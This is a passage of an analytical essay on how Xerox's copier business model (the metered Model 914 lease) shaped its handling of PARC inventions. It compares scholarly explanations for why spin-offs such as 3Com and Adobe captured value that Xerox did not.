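# Xerox PARC's spin-off companies and the business-model explanation of the value Xerox lost

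## Xerox, its copier business and its research center

Xerox Corporation, the American company that brought the plain-paper copier into offices, opened a computer research laboratory in California in 1970. Over the next decade the laboratory, the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), developed a personal computer, a network to connect such computers and a laser printer. Xerox earned a good deal from some of this work. But between 1979 and 1998 researchers and investors formed 35 companies around technology from Xerox's laboratories, and by June 2000 two of them were worth more than Xerox. Xerox had a market value of roughly $13 billion, compared with about $17 billion for 3Com, which had grown out of PARC's networking technology, and more than $15 billion for Adobe, which two PARC researchers had founded to sell printing software.

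Share prices on one day near the top of the internet boom are a rough measure of value, but the gap still needs explaining. In *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation*, Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) argue that Xerox judged the new technology by the way its copiers made money, and that the companies that later succeeded with the same technology did so by finding other ways to make money from it. This differs from an obvious explanation, that Xerox's managers did not understand what their scientists had made. Their argument depends on what "business model" means and on how the copier business worked.

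### Business models, latent value and spin-offs

In ordinary use a business model is the way a company makes money. When Chesbrough and Rosenbloom searched the World Wide Web for the phrase in May 2000 they got 107,000 results; a database of economics journals gave them three, none of which used the phrase in this sense. They therefore wrote a definition of their own, a list of six functions. In plain words, whoever draws up a business model has to:

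1. say what the product does for the people who use it (the "value proposition");
2. choose the customers, and decide how they will pay, whether by purchase, rent, subscription or a fee for each use;
3. lay out the work the firm must do to make and deliver the product, together with the complementary assets this takes, meaning the other things a firm needs to profit from an invention, such as factories, sales channels and repair staff;
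4. estimate the costs and the likely profit;
5. place the firm in its value network, the suppliers, customers and makers of compatible products around the business, and identify its competitors;
6. work out how the firm will gain an advantage over rivals and keep it.

*Why Companies Should Have Open Business Models*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives a shorter definition that reduces the six to two, in which a business model creates value and captures a portion of that value for the firm. An invention may be worth a great deal to its users but bring its owner almost nothing.

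Chesbrough and Rosenbloom hold that a technology has no single value, in the sense of what a buyer will pay. Different customers want different things from it, so the money it brings in depends on the form in which a firm offers it and on the terms. They use "latent value" for what a technology could be worth under a business model that nobody has yet applied to it. The idea is useful, but nobody can measure latent value in advance. Observers infer it after a company has made the money, when it is easy to attribute every success to the business model and every failure to the lack of one. The claim that value depends on the business model can be tested only where several firms work with similar technology under different models, which is why the companies that left Xerox are interesting.

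The figure of 35 spin-offs comes from a survey by Chesbrough, who counted companies that met three criteria. Xerox had to have started the technology at one of its research centers or worked on it there for at least a year, at least one Xerox researcher had to have left with the technology to work for the company, and the company had to be new and legally separate from Xerox. Xerox's approval was not required, so the 35 include both ventures it sponsored and ventures whose founders simply quit. Chesbrough excluded technology that Xerox only licensed or sold to others. He also excluded technology that its researchers took to existing firms, because its effect would be hard to separate from that of the firm's other activities. The 35 are therefore not a full account of what others earned from Xerox's research. They leave out Microsoft, for instance, although Microsoft Word had a precursor at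 PARC.

### The Model 914

The business that paid for PARC began with a single machine. Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, invented the process it used, xerography, and made his first copy in a rented room in Queens, New York, in 1938. Xerography relies on a material that conducts electricity much better when light strikes it. As Smithsonian magazine's *Making Copies* explains, a copier gives a surface of such material a static charge and projects the image of a page onto it. The charge drains away where the white of the page reflects light and remains where the print is dark. Powdered ink sticks to the charged areas, and the copier transfers it to ordinary paper and fuses it there.

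More than twenty companies turned Carlson down. In 1947 the Haloid Company, a small maker of photographic paper in Rochester, New York, took a license to develop the process. The company had made a profit of $101,000 the year before. It renamed itself Haloid Xerox in 1958 and Xerox in 1961. According to Xerox's *The Story of Xerography*, the company spent about $12.5 million developing the Model 914 office copier, more than it had earned in the whole of the 1950s.

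Each 914 cost about $2,000 to manufacture, while a typical office copier of the time sold for about $300. Sellers of those cheaper machines added a modest markup to the equipment and made their real profit on the special paper and chemicals it used, much as a razor company profits from blades. The cheaper machines made poor copies. Those from 3M's Thermo-Fax darkened with time, and those from Kodak's Verifax came out damp. The 914 made sharp, dry copies on plain paper, but a company selling it in the usual way would have had to charge several times the usual price and would have had no treated paper to sell afterwards.

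Haloid looked for a larger partner, and Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined. IBM had relied on a study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, whose analysts could not name a use for which the machine was unusually well suited and concluded that it had "no future in the office-copying-equipment market." Chesbrough and Rosenbloom attribute this conclusion to the consultants' assumption that customers would be charged in the existing way, in which case few offices would have paid thousands of dollars for a machine to make a few hundred copies a month. In his memoir *My Years with Xerox*, Haloid's head of research, Dessauer (1971), writes that Thomas J. Watson of IBM saw the copier demonstrated on television and telephoned the next day to suggest a joint program. Haloid's president, Joseph Wilson, refused because the company had already gone too far on its own. Watson changed his mind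 because he saw the machine work, not because he had heard of a new pricing plan, so at least part of what the studies had missed was the appeal of the product.

Haloid brought the 914 to market by itself in September 1959 and shipped the first one to a customer the following March. It leased the machine for $95 a month, which covered all service and 2,000 copies. Each further copy cost about 4 cents. Customers could return the machine for any reason on 15 days' notice.

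Chesbrough and Rosenbloom present these terms as an answer to the high cost of the equipment, but Dessauer remembers the problem as one of fairness. A law office making fifty copies a day would never agree to pay the same rent as an insurance company with thousands of employees. The managers spent several meetings on this until one of them, perhaps Wilson, noticed a secretary using a postage meter. This gave them the idea of putting a meter on each copier and selling copies instead of machines. Judge Newman (1975), in *SCM Corporation v. Xerox Corporation*, later called the dispute over whether a Xerox customer was leasing a machine or buying the copies "almost metaphysical".

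Some simple arithmetic shows what Haloid was betting on. Suppose a month of 20 working days, and set the lease income against the $2,000 manufacturing cost alone:

| Copies per working day | Copies per month | Monthly income | Customer's average price per copy | Months to recover $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | $95 | 23.8 cents | 21 |
| 100 | 2,000 | $95 | 4.8 cents | 21 |
| 500 | 10,000 | $415 | 4.2 cents | 4.8 |
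| 2,000 | 40,000 | $1,615 | 4.0 cents | 1.2 |

In the last row, for example, the customer pays $95 for the first 2,000 copies and $1,520 for the other 38,000, at 4 cents each.

The first two rows describe the market in 1959, when the average office copier made 15 to 20 copies a day and nine out of ten made fewer than 100. Haloid's monthly allowance therefore covered nearly everything that existing users copied. If their habits had stayed the same, almost no customer would have paid more than the basic $95, and each machine would have needed close to two years to earn back its manufacturing cost, even though the customer could return it after two weeks. To make a profit, Haloid needed customers to make more copies than they were making in 1959.

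These figures leave out the cost of service and supplies, as well as the $12.5 million development cost. Dessauer reports that Haloid expected a service call to cost it $25 on average. One call a month would cut the monthly income from a lightly used machine to $70 and lengthen the recovery time from 21 months to almost 29. The same call would make little difference for a machine making 2,000 copies a day, although a machine used that heavily presumably needed more calls. The cost of supplies also rises with every copy, so the true recovery time in the last row was longer than 1.2 months.

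Chesbrough and Rosenbloom give 2,000 copies a day as the average for users, but Smithsonian magazine attributes 2,000 to 3,000 a day only to the first companies that received the machine, which may well have had the most to copy. Haloid's engineers had guessed that very heavy users might reach 10,000 copies a month at peak periods. It is probably safest to read the last row of the table as describing a busy early machine. The difference matters little, since even at 10,000 copies a month a 914 recovered its manufacturing cost in about five months.

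The number of machines was perhaps not such a surprise. Xerox's own history mentions predictions of 5,000 placements in three years, and the company had shipped 10,000 machines by the end of 1962. But Dessauer recalls market researchers telling the company to expect about 5,000 leases in 1960 and 7,500 more in 1961, which is more than it managed to ship, partly because the factory could not keep up with orders. On his figures, nobody had foreseen how much customers would copy on each machine, and the lease was written so that Haloid earned more when they copied more.

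Net income rose from $2 million in 1959 to $22.6 million in 1963. Revenue grew around 41 percent a year, from about $30 million when the 914 appeared to $2.5 billion in 1972. The lease explains only part of this growth. It let customers find out at little risk how much they wanted to copy, but they wanted to copy because the machine was easy to use and the copies were good. Patents also helped by keeping other firms from making a plain-paper copier that might have undercut the 4-cent price. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Xerox Corp*, a summary of a Federal Trade Commission case, puts Xerox's share of plain-paper copier revenue in 1971 at 95 percent. Haloid never tried selling the 914 outright to some customers while leasing it to others, so there is no direct way to tell how much the lease contributed. The 914's history shows only that a machine that looked hopeless under one set of terms made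 a fortune under another, and that competent analysts badly misjudged it when they considered only the first set.

By the late 1970s the copier business had settled into a pattern that the same six functions can describe. Xerox's customers were large corporations and government bodies, and it offered them high-quality copies in high volume at a low monthly rate. It designed and made most of its machines, sold them through its own sales force, repaired them with its own technicians and financed the customers itself. It also made paper. Xerox earned modest profits on equipment and most of its profit from supplies, service and the charge per copy. It neither needed nor sought partners, and it relied on better technology and products to compete. Its managers drew on this experience for their rules of thumb for judging new proposals, which management scholars call a dominant logic.

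### PARC and the Star

Growth in copier revenue began to flatten at the end of the 1960s. C. Peter McColough, who had run sales and marketing for the 914 copier and became chief executive in 1968, wanted Xerox to move beyond copying into what he called "the architecture of information." In 1969 he bought Scientific Data Systems, a computer manufacturer, for about a billion dollars, and in 1970 he established PARC to provide the technical lead. The computer business soon collapsed, and Xerox closed it in 1975, leaving PARC's computer scientists without the part of the company that might naturally have made and sold their machines.

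The laboratory did extremely well, with generous budgets and few limits on what its researchers could explore. Myers and Smith, members of Xerox's research management, wrote in their 1998 case study *Xerox* that the laboratory had a staff of about 300 and produced several of the basic inventions of office computing. The Alto was a prototype of the personal computer. Ethernet was a local area network that linked the computers in a building so that they could exchange data. The laser printer formed its image with a laser beam and printed it by xerography. The graphical user interface let a person give commands by pointing with a mouse at symbols and windows on the screen instead of typing. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom add client–server computing, in which desktop machines use files and services on a shared computer, and the forerunner of PostScript, a language for describing a page's appearance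 to a printer.

Xerox commercialized some of PARC's work itself. In 1977 it introduced a high-speed laser printer, which became a large and profitable business. The printer suited Xerox because, like its copiers, it was a big, fast machine that put marks on paper, and the company could sell and service it in much the same way.

Xerox made slower progress with the computers. It set up an Office Products Division in Dallas, which was selling a stand-alone electronic word processor in 1977. Resistance from corporate executives held back products that used PARC's more advanced workstations and networks. In 1979 the company offered a first "office system," which connected word processors and printers by Ethernet. In 1981 it introduced the Star workstation, the centerpiece of a complete office automation system.

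Xerox sold the Star as a turnkey system that combined hardware, software and service. All of the technology was proprietary to Xerox, and customers could not add other companies' equipment or programs. A workstation cost $16,995. Even a system for three users cost more than $100,000 with the necessary network and a shared printer, and the workstations made up only about half of that. Xerox sold mainly to Fortune 1000 companies, through a direct sales force supported by a field service organization.

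Chesbrough and Rosenbloom see many elements of the copier business repeated in how Xerox sold the Star. The resemblance is clear in the choice of customers, the sales force, the service organization and the insistence on supplying everything. But Xerox initially offered the Star for purchase, without the kind of metered lease that had got the 914 into offices. A copier customer in 1960 risked $95 and could cancel on two weeks' notice, while a Star customer had to commit the full price before finding out what the machine was good for. These terms were closer to those Arthur D. Little had imagined for the 914 than to those Haloid actually used. It is unclear whether a metered lease could have worked for a workstation, since a computer has no obvious unit of use that corresponds to a copy.

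Some scientists at PARC thought more could be done with their inventions. They found Xerox slow, or disagreed with its policy of selling only whole systems and keeping the technical specifications to itself. One alternative was an open standard, a published specification that other firms may build to, so that a printer from one company works with a computer from another. A firm that publishes such a standard gives up control over who uses it and hopes to gain from a much larger market. The idea was unfamiliar in 1979, when IBM, Apple and the Digital Equipment Corporation, like Xerox, built their computers around closely guarded technology.

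Researchers who left also had to find money, since copier profits would no longer pay for their work. Several turned to venture capital, money that investors put into young companies in return for part ownership and usually seats on the board. Most of the new firms took a single component from the Xerox system, such as the network or the printing language, and tried to build a business on that alone. As a result, during the 1980s and 1990s Xerox sold a number of PARC's technologies inside its integrated systems, while independent companies sold PARC technology as separate products.

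## How a successful business model can filter out new technologies

In Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's explanation of the departures from Xerox, managers whose company succeeds with one business model draw rules of thumb from that success and use them to judge new technology. A proposal that would need other customers, other prices or outside partners then looks worthless to them, however good the technology is. The inventors leave, and outside the company they can try other ways of making money. In an earlier essay for *Managing Technical Risk*, a report by Branscomb, Morse and colleagues (2000), Chesbrough and Rosenbloom called the role of the business model "dual-edged", since the model that makes a company rich also narrows what its managers will consider.

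Other scholars accept that the inventors leave but disagree about why. Some of their explanations imply that Xerox misjudged its own inventions, while others imply that it gave up little value it could have captured.

### Where the rules of thumb come from

The idea of a dominant logic comes from Prahalad and Bettis's (1986) *The Dominant Logic*, which examined why some companies that expand into several lines of business do well and others do badly. The best-known statistical study had explained less than 20 percent of the variation in performance. Prahalad and Bettis suggested that how top managers think explained part of the rest. Managers cannot study every event from scratch, so they sort events into categories learned from experience, usually in the company's largest or oldest business. This saves time while the business stays the same, but the categories may be wrong for a new one.

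To explain how such habits form, they drew on several fields. Psychologists had shown that people repeat behavior that is rewarded, and executives are rewarded by market success. Psychologists had also shown that people rely on the information that comes to mind most easily, which for executives is their knowledge of the main business. Research on chess had found that a strong club player can recall about 1,300 familiar positions and a master about 50,000, and that both choose moves largely by remembering what worked before. If the rules of chess changed, much of that knowledge would lose its value.

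Prahalad and Bettis thought that managers were most at risk of running a new business by the old one's rules when the company had developed the new business itself. When a company buys an unfamiliar business, managers can see that the business is different and often leave it alone for a while. They are less likely to notice the difference in a business developed inside the company, especially if it uses similar technology. Texas Instruments ran its calculators, digital watches and personal computers by the rules that had worked for semiconductors, and failed. IBM recognized early that personal computers were a different business and gave them an independent unit.

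Success also makes the rules harder to give up. According to Prahalad and Bettis, companies usually change their dominant logic only after a crisis, and even then tend to try the old methods first. The copier's long run of growth had given Xerox's managers little reason to doubt what they knew.

Prahalad and Bettis themselves called this theory conceptual, and it can easily become circular. Bettis and Prahalad (1995), in *The dominant logic*, later discussed the logic as a filter, but nobody can observe a filter in managers' minds. If a historian infers it from the projects the managers refused, it cannot then explain the refusals. Grant (1988), in *On ‘dominant logic’, relatedness and the link between diversity and performance*, proposed examining the functions and systems of corporate management instead. A little evidence of this kind exists for Xerox. Cassiman and Ueda (2002), in *Optimal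 Project Rejection and New Firm Start-ups*, cite a 1998 case study by Lerner and Hunt, who found that Xerox's managers assessed product ideas by several criteria. Besides having a promising technology, a product had to suit the company's existing means of delivery, such as its sales force. This supports the claim that Xerox screened ideas by their fit with the current business, but it also suggests that the managers knew they were doing so.

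### Fast copiers and slow ones

Because Xerox charged by the copy, it built ever faster copiers, kept them running as much of the time as possible and neglected slow ones. David Kearns, a later chief executive, recalled that a slow copier was "money plucked out of our pocket."

An example with invented speeds shows why this was reasonable. At 4 cents a copy, a machine that makes 10 copies a minute earns 40 cents for every minute it runs, and one that makes 60 earns $2.40. The faster machine brings in more money in a busy copying room, where people are waiting to use it. In a small office that makes 400 copies a month, speed hardly matters, since either machine earns $16 a month. A single service call at, say, $25 would cost Xerox more than that. Xerox could protect itself with a monthly minimum like the Model 914's, but the small office would then pay a high price for each copy.

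Under Xerox's terms, small offices were therefore poor customers, and a manager would have been right to choose a fast copier over a slow one. The slow copier would have lost money unless Xerox also changed other parts of its business, for example by selling the machine outright through dealers and leaving repairs to them.

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Xerox ended in a consent decree, a settlement that required Xerox to license its patents and to sell its machines as well as lease them. Kodak and IBM then entered the market for large copiers. Japanese manufacturers entered at the low end, where Xerox was weak, and Chesbrough and Rosenbloom note that their product designs, prices and distribution all differed from Xerox's.

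This fits the theory, but it does not show that Xerox's managers overlooked small copiers. Before the decree, Xerox's patents let it leave small offices unserved without losing them to another maker of plain-paper copiers. Its managers may also have feared that customers would replace expensive leased machines with cheap ones.

### Failing to see the value, or declining it

Writers on Xerox often merge two claims. One is that Xerox's managers could not see that a technology was valuable. The other is that they saw it could be valuable to somebody but judged that the company could not capture the value.

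Chesbrough and Rosenbloom lean toward the claim that a successful business model keeps managers from seeing a new technology's potential. They assume that managers' knowledge is limited and biased by earlier success, and they note that Prahalad's later work with Gary Hamel, on companies' core competences, assumes more rational managers. But their evidence is mixed. Xerox licensed its Ethernet patents for very little because it wanted other companies' computers to work with its printers, a strategic choice that they say made good sense for its existing business. They infer from the terms of the license that managers overlooked other uses for Ethernet. In the dispute over the technology behind Adobe, the head of Xerox's printing division had heard the proposal for an open standard and objected that Xerox would make no money from it. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that he was arguably at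 least partly right.

The two claims imply different remedies. If managers could not see the value, Xerox needed to involve other people in the decision. Prahalad and Bettis recommend top teams with varied experience, protection for dissent, and rewards for executives who experiment, even when the project fails. If the managers correctly judged that Xerox could not capture the value, a more varied team would have made the same decision. Xerox could then have done better only by charging more for the technology or keeping a share in the new company.

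A third position, between these two, is probably closest to what Chesbrough and Rosenbloom mean. A manager can recognize a good invention, see correctly that the present business will not profit from it, and still be unable to imagine a business that would. They argue that nobody can list all the workable business models for a new technology in advance. If so, Xerox's managers were no worse at seeing them than the inventors or anyone else. A start-up's advantage would then be that it has to keep looking for a workable model, while a large company can return to its main business. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom say only that a start-up "seems likely to be less constrained," and the caution is sensible, since founders who learned business at Xerox could have taken its habits with them.

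### Missing complementary assets

Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, offers an explanation that does not depend on managers' perceptions. He argues that inventing firms often earn less from an invention than customers and imitators do because, where imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives the example of the British company EMI, which brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight. It also lists Xerox's office computer, which failed, although Apple succeeded with the Macintosh, which used Xerox's ideas of the mouse and icons.

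An inventor can usually contract for the use of generic assets, such as the ordinary factory equipment that can make running shoes. Other assets are specialized, like the repair shops Mazda needed when it introduced its rotary engine, which had to be equipped for that engine and were of little use without it. An inventor with a strong patent has time to build such assets, but if protection is weak, a better-equipped imitator may take the market first.

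Before an industry settles on a dominant design, firms compete mainly over what the product should be. They make it in small numbers, and specialized assets matter little. Once buyers agree on a design, competition shifts to price, and firms need large factories and good distribution.

Xerox had plenty of assets, but its sales force and technicians were set up to sell and service copiers for large organizations. A network product for personal computers needed dealers and compatibility with other companies' machines. On Teece's account, Xerox might therefore have failed to profit from PARC's work even if its managers had fully understood it.

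Teece's argument accounts less well for which companies succeeded, because a new company run by former PARC researchers had fewer assets than Xerox. It fits IBM better, since IBM entered personal computing with a machine that nobody considered advanced and had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. A start-up could still do well if it arrived before a dominant design emerged, or if it could obtain what it lacked by contract. But Xerox could have signed contracts with dealers too. Its lack of assets explains why it was badly placed at the start, but not why it didn't acquire them.

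### Existing customers

A successful firm's existing customers may lead it to filter out new technologies. Christensen and Rosenbloom (2014) report in *Explaining the Attacker's Advantage*, a reprint of their 1995 article, that established firms led in new technology, even radical technology, when it met the needs of customers in their existing value network, while new firms led when it served different users in an emerging network. Engineers may then improve the product faster than customers in the established market require, until it is good enough for them too and the new firm can take that market as well.

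On this view, a manager may understand an invention perfectly and still assign the engineers to whatever present customers will buy. This differs less from a dominant logic than it looks. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen writes that a firm's past choices of market determine how it perceives the economic value of a new technology, and that these perceptions shape the rewards it expects and where it puts its money (reproduced in Bjarnason, *Value networks*). Rosenbloom also co-wrote both papers. The value-network version is more practical because an outsider can find out who a company's customers are more easily than how its managers think.

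The laser printer fits this explanation well. It was a radical product, but Xerox's existing customers wanted it, and Xerox led. The Star is harder to explain this way, because Xerox sold it to the same kind of large corporation that leased its copiers and still did badly. Perhaps the Star lost to a product from an emerging network, since the IBM PC appeared the same year and companies could later link such machines together. But this interpretation is made in hindsight, and it leaves open whether corporations in 1981 had any need that the Star met at its price.

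### Harm to current products, and a reasoned refusal

A company may also refuse an invention because it would take sales from its existing products. Economists have long argued that a newcomer has more reason to introduce a drastic innovation because it has no sales to lose. This may apply to small copiers, but it applies less obviously to PARC's networks, which made Xerox's own printers more useful. An open printing language, however, could have hurt Xerox by helping other companies' printers compete.

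Cassiman and Ueda include this fear in a mathematical model of a company that refuses projects for good reasons. Scientists in the company's laboratory make discoveries at unpredictable times, and three numbers describe each project:

- *u* is its value on its own, if whoever undertakes it has to buy all the necessary resources on the market.
- *a* is its fit, meaning what the company would save by using assets it already owns. A start-up cannot make this saving.
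- *b* is its effect on the company's existing business, which is negative if the new product takes sales from the old ones. The company feels this effect whether it undertakes the project itself or a start-up does.

The company's managers or sales force can handle only so many projects, and the company cannot easily reverse its choice. A project accepted today may therefore use up room for a better one later. Cassiman and Ueda write *V* for the value of keeping that room free. The combined gain to the company and the scientist is *a* + *b* + *u* − *V* if the company keeps the project, *b* + *u* if the scientist takes it to a start-up, and zero if they shelve it.

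Since *b* + *u* appears in both of the first two expressions, the choice between keeping a project and releasing it depends only on whether *a* is larger than *V*. The project's own profitability drops out. The following invented figures, in millions of dollars with *V* set at 10, show the possible outcomes:

| Project | *a* | *b* | *u* | Gain inside | Gain outside | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
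| Suits the existing sales force | 15 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 7 | Keep it |
| Needs new customers | 3 | 1 | 20 | 14 | 21 | Let it go |
| Helps existing products but loses money alone | 2 | 6 | −3 | −5 | 3 | Subsidize a start-up |
| Takes sales from existing products | 4 | −12 | 8 | −10 | −4 | Shelve it |

The project that needs new customers is the most valuable of the four. Even inside the company, it would be worth 24 before subtracting *V*, compared with 22 for the project that suits the sales force. The company is still right to let it go, because keeping it would save 3 but use up room worth 10.

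The last row shows that fear of lost sales does not by itself explain why inventors leave. If the scientist starts a company, she gains 8 and her employer loses 12, so the employer would do better to pay her between 8 and 12 to drop the project. Harmful projects should therefore tend to disappear, unless the scientist can leave freely and the two sides fail to agree on a price.

In the model, *V* rises when inventions come more often, because a company that expects another good idea soon can wait for one that fits. By this reasoning, the parent of a laboratory as productive as PARC should refuse many inventions, so refusals alone are not evidence of poor judgment.

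Cassiman and Ueda offer two kinds of evidence against the view that parent companies refuse projects by mistake or never hear of them. Founders have typically shown the idea to their employer before leaving. In a study of the laser industry, the firms that produced many start-ups also survived longer than others, though a firm that lasts longer has more years in which employees can leave to found start-ups.

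Cassiman and Ueda's model leaves out the point Chesbrough and Rosenbloom care about most. It assumes that company and scientist both know *a*, *b* and *u* when they negotiate, so nobody has to search for a way to make money from the invention. If *u* depends on a business model nobody has tried, the company cannot make the calculation. Cassiman and Ueda acknowledge that the fit and profitability of real projects are uncertain. They also take the company's capacity as given, though they note that some firms, such as 3M, seem to have more of it. It is hard to say what limited Xerox's capacity. It may have been the attention of its managers and sales force. It was probably not money, since Xerox had been able to buy a whole computer manufacturer.

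### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Projects that leave | Projects that succeed outside | Would a better-informed parent have kept them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant logic | Those that need other customers, prices or partners, including some the parent could have profited from | Those whose founders find a different business model | Often, if it was also willing to run a second kind of business |
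| Complementary assets | Those for which the parent lacks specialized assets | Those with strong patents, an early start or assets available by contract | Only if it could build or buy the assets |
| Existing customers | Those for users the parent does not serve, whether or not the technology is radical | Those that win new users and later reach the parent's market | Probably not, while present customers promised better returns |
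| Harm to current products | Few, unless inventors can leave without agreement | Those that take sales from the parent | It might have shelved them |
| Reasoned refusal | Those that fit poorly, even very profitable ones | Those with high value on their own; subsidized start-ups do less well | No |

Most of these explanations predict that projects unlike the parent's main business will leave. Xerox's successful spin-offs did sell to different customers in different ways, but that is weak evidence that a dominant logic was the cause. The same pattern would appear if Xerox had lacked the right assets or had sensibly refused projects that did not fit.

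What the founders did after leaving is more informative. If they already had the successful business model in mind and had explained it to Xerox, the company refused a known opportunity, perhaps with good reason. If they found that business model only later, Xerox never had the opportunity to consider, and nobody could have made the calculation in Cassiman and Ueda's model at the time.

The terms on which a project leaves also suggest whether the parent company saw its value. A parent that sees value in a project it cannot use should ask for shares or a substantial fee, at least where it owns the patents, while one that sees no value will let the project go for almost nothing. But a parent may also deliberately charge little because it expects the new company's product to increase demand for its own, as Xerox did when it licensed Ethernet.

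## Six spin-offs compared: 3Com, Adobe, SynOptics, Metaphor, LiveWorks and Documentum

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom compared six of the 35 companies to find out what founders did with Xerox's technology after they left. They traced how each company first planned to make money, whether the plan changed and how the company fared. They relied on published histories and on interviews, including three from 1999 with Robert Metcalfe of 3Com, Charles Geschke of Adobe and David Liddle of Metaphor, who were recalling decisions made up to twenty years earlier.

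Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose the six for variety and did not claim they represented the other 29. Metaphor and LiveWorks had borrowed heavily from Xerox's business model and changed little of it, so the model's effects were easier to follow. Both failed commercially. The other four, 3Com, Adobe, SynOptics and Documentum, created substantial economic value.

### 3Com

Metcalfe invented Ethernet at PARC, where researchers were using it by 1975. He grew impatient with Xerox's indecision about selling it and left in January 1979. The next month he met Gordon Bell, who ran research and development at the Digital Equipment Corporation, then the world's second-largest computer company. Bell asked him to design a similar network for Digital. According to Computer Weekly, Metcalfe declined out of loyalty to Xerox and because he had already designed the best network he knew how to, so a second one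 could only be worse. Bell wrote to Xerox instead, and Metcalfe helped bring the two companies together.

Metcalfe also brought in Intel. According to History of Computer Communications' *Robert Metcalfe and the Founding of 3Com*, which quotes many of the participants, he heard by chance that Intel had a fast new chip technology and was looking for uses for it. He telephoned Intel, and when he visited, thirty or forty people were waiting to hear why the company should make an Ethernet chip. Digital, Intel and Xerox published their joint specification as an open standard on September 30, 1980.

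Xerox gave Metcalfe a non-exclusive license to its four Ethernet patents for a single payment of $1,000. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom take the low price as a sign that Xerox's managers overlooked other uses for the technology. But Liddle, who headed the Xerox division that developed the Star, recalls that he did not want the network to be proprietary. Competitors were telling customers that Ethernet would always be expensive, so he wanted Intel to make cheap chips and Digital, which had a reputation for inexpensive equipment, to build products with them. "I wanted to start an industry at that moment," he told History of Computer Communications.

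If Liddle remembers correctly, at least one senior manager at Xerox understood how an open standard could create a market. But he wanted that market to make Xerox's own systems cheaper and easier to connect, and he describes no plan for Xerox to sell network parts to owners of other companies' computers. Xerox also kept secret the protocols, or rules, that its machines used to exchange data over Ethernet, so 3Com wrote its first software for TCP, a public-domain protocol.

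Metcalfe and a colleague, Gregory Shaw, had incorporated 3Com in June 1979. They meant to sell networks for personal computers, although no personal computer needed one yet. In the meantime, 3Com supported itself with contracts. General Electric paid it $300,000 to $400,000 to work on a home network, which let the company grow from one person to ten. Exxon then paid for the development of 3Com's first three products, which linked Digital's minicomputers, each shared by many people in a department. In February 1981, three venture capital funds invested $1.1 million after insisting that the company hire an experienced executive. It hired Bill Krause, who had managed the growth of Hewlett-Packard's minicomputer business.

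That spring 3Com's managers considered two products they could have sold immediately. One was a network card for existing personal computers such as the Apple II. The other was a terminal server, a box that connects simple screens and keyboards to a larger computer. A rival, Ungermann-Bass, was growing quickly by selling terminal servers. According to History of Computer Communications' *3Com*, Metcalfe rejected both products. He considered terminals a poor use of Ethernet, and spending $4,300 to connect an Apple II that cost about $1,500 made little sense. He preferred to wait for a better personal computer.

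When IBM introduced its PC in August 1981, 3Com had nothing to sell for it. In the year to May 1982, 3Com lost $690,000 on revenue of $1.8 million, and it had less than a year's cash left. Two former Hewlett-Packard employees whom Krause had hired then devised a line of products for the IBM PC, according to History of Computer Communications. The line, which 3Com launched in October 1982, included an adapter card that connected a computer to a network and software that let several computers share files and printers. With a new Ethernet chip, 3Com could charge $950 per computer, compared with about $3,000 for a connection a few years before. History of Computer Communications credits Metcalfe, who was by then running sales, with increasing sales to a million dollars a month. 3Com went public in March 1984.

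Metcalfe first expected 3Com to make everything itself and sell through its own sales force, as most of the industry did. After leaving Xerox, he and his wife compiled a directory of independent vendors of local networks across the United States. They sold many hundreds of copies at $125 each and updated it for five years. From this work, he learned how many dealers already existed, so 3Com decided to sell through independent resellers instead.

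3Com therefore changed its product, price and sales channel, but kept the customers Metcalfe had originally wanted. In 1981 the market favored terminal servers, and a founder more willing to revise his plan might have followed Ungermann-Bass into that market. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom suggest that Ungermann-Bass's early success tied it to a business model poorly suited to personal computers. If so, even a young company can have the problem they see at Xerox. Metcalfe's stubbornness about customers seems to have mattered as much as his flexibility about dealers. He was also lucky that IBM launched a suitable computer before 3Com ran out of money.

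### Adobe

Xerox workstations sent pages to the printer in Interpress, a page description language from PARC that worked only with Xerox printers. Geschke and his colleague John Warnock wanted Xerox to make Interpress an open standard, as it was doing with Ethernet. Robert Adams, the head of Xerox's printing division, resisted because he saw no money in it for Xerox. Geschke recalled that Xerox wanted an industry standard but also wanted "to control everything at the same time." After arguing for more than a year, the two men left in the early 1980s and founded Adobe, whose first product, PostScript, grew out of the work on Interpress.

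When Adobe's founders left Xerox, they planned to build and sell a turnkey publishing system. This would have required a sales force and repair staff much like Xerox's, and several other companies were planning the same thing. Adobe later became rich with a different plan.

Two outsiders persuaded Adobe's founders to change their plan. Gordon Bell, who had taught Geschke in graduate school, advised them not to build the whole system. Steve Jobs of Apple told them he did not want their hardware and asked to buy just the software. They refused, but agreed when he later proposed licensing it instead. Geschke said of the resulting business plan, "It wasn't there in the beginning."

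Licensing suited PostScript because the software and its digital fonts were expensive to develop but cost almost nothing to copy. Adobe could earn money on every PostScript printer that Apple or Hewlett-Packard sold, without building a factory or employing anyone to repair printers. As more programs and printers worked with PostScript, switching to another language also became more expensive for customers.

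Adobe is Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's clearest example of a changed business model, but its history also makes Adams look more reasonable. Warnock and Geschke evidently had no good answer to his objection yet, since their first plan was to sell complete systems. Xerox could not have approved the licensing business, because they had not yet thought of it. Even if they had, Xerox might have had good reason to refuse, since licensing would have helped competing printers.

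The founders' reply to Jobs also weakens the idea that leaving a large company frees people from its habits. About two years after they began arguing for openness, they still wanted to sell whole systems, and their most important customer had to ask twice for something else. Independence helped mainly because Adobe needed customers and had no established business to protect when a customer made an unexpected offer.

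### SynOptics

Andrew Ludwick and Ronald Schmidt left Xerox in 1985 to commercialize Schmidt's work on running Ethernet over new kinds of cable. Ethernet then used a single coaxial cable that ran from one computer to the next. Schmidt had made it work over fiber-optic cable in a star layout, with a separate line from each computer to a central point such as a wiring closet.

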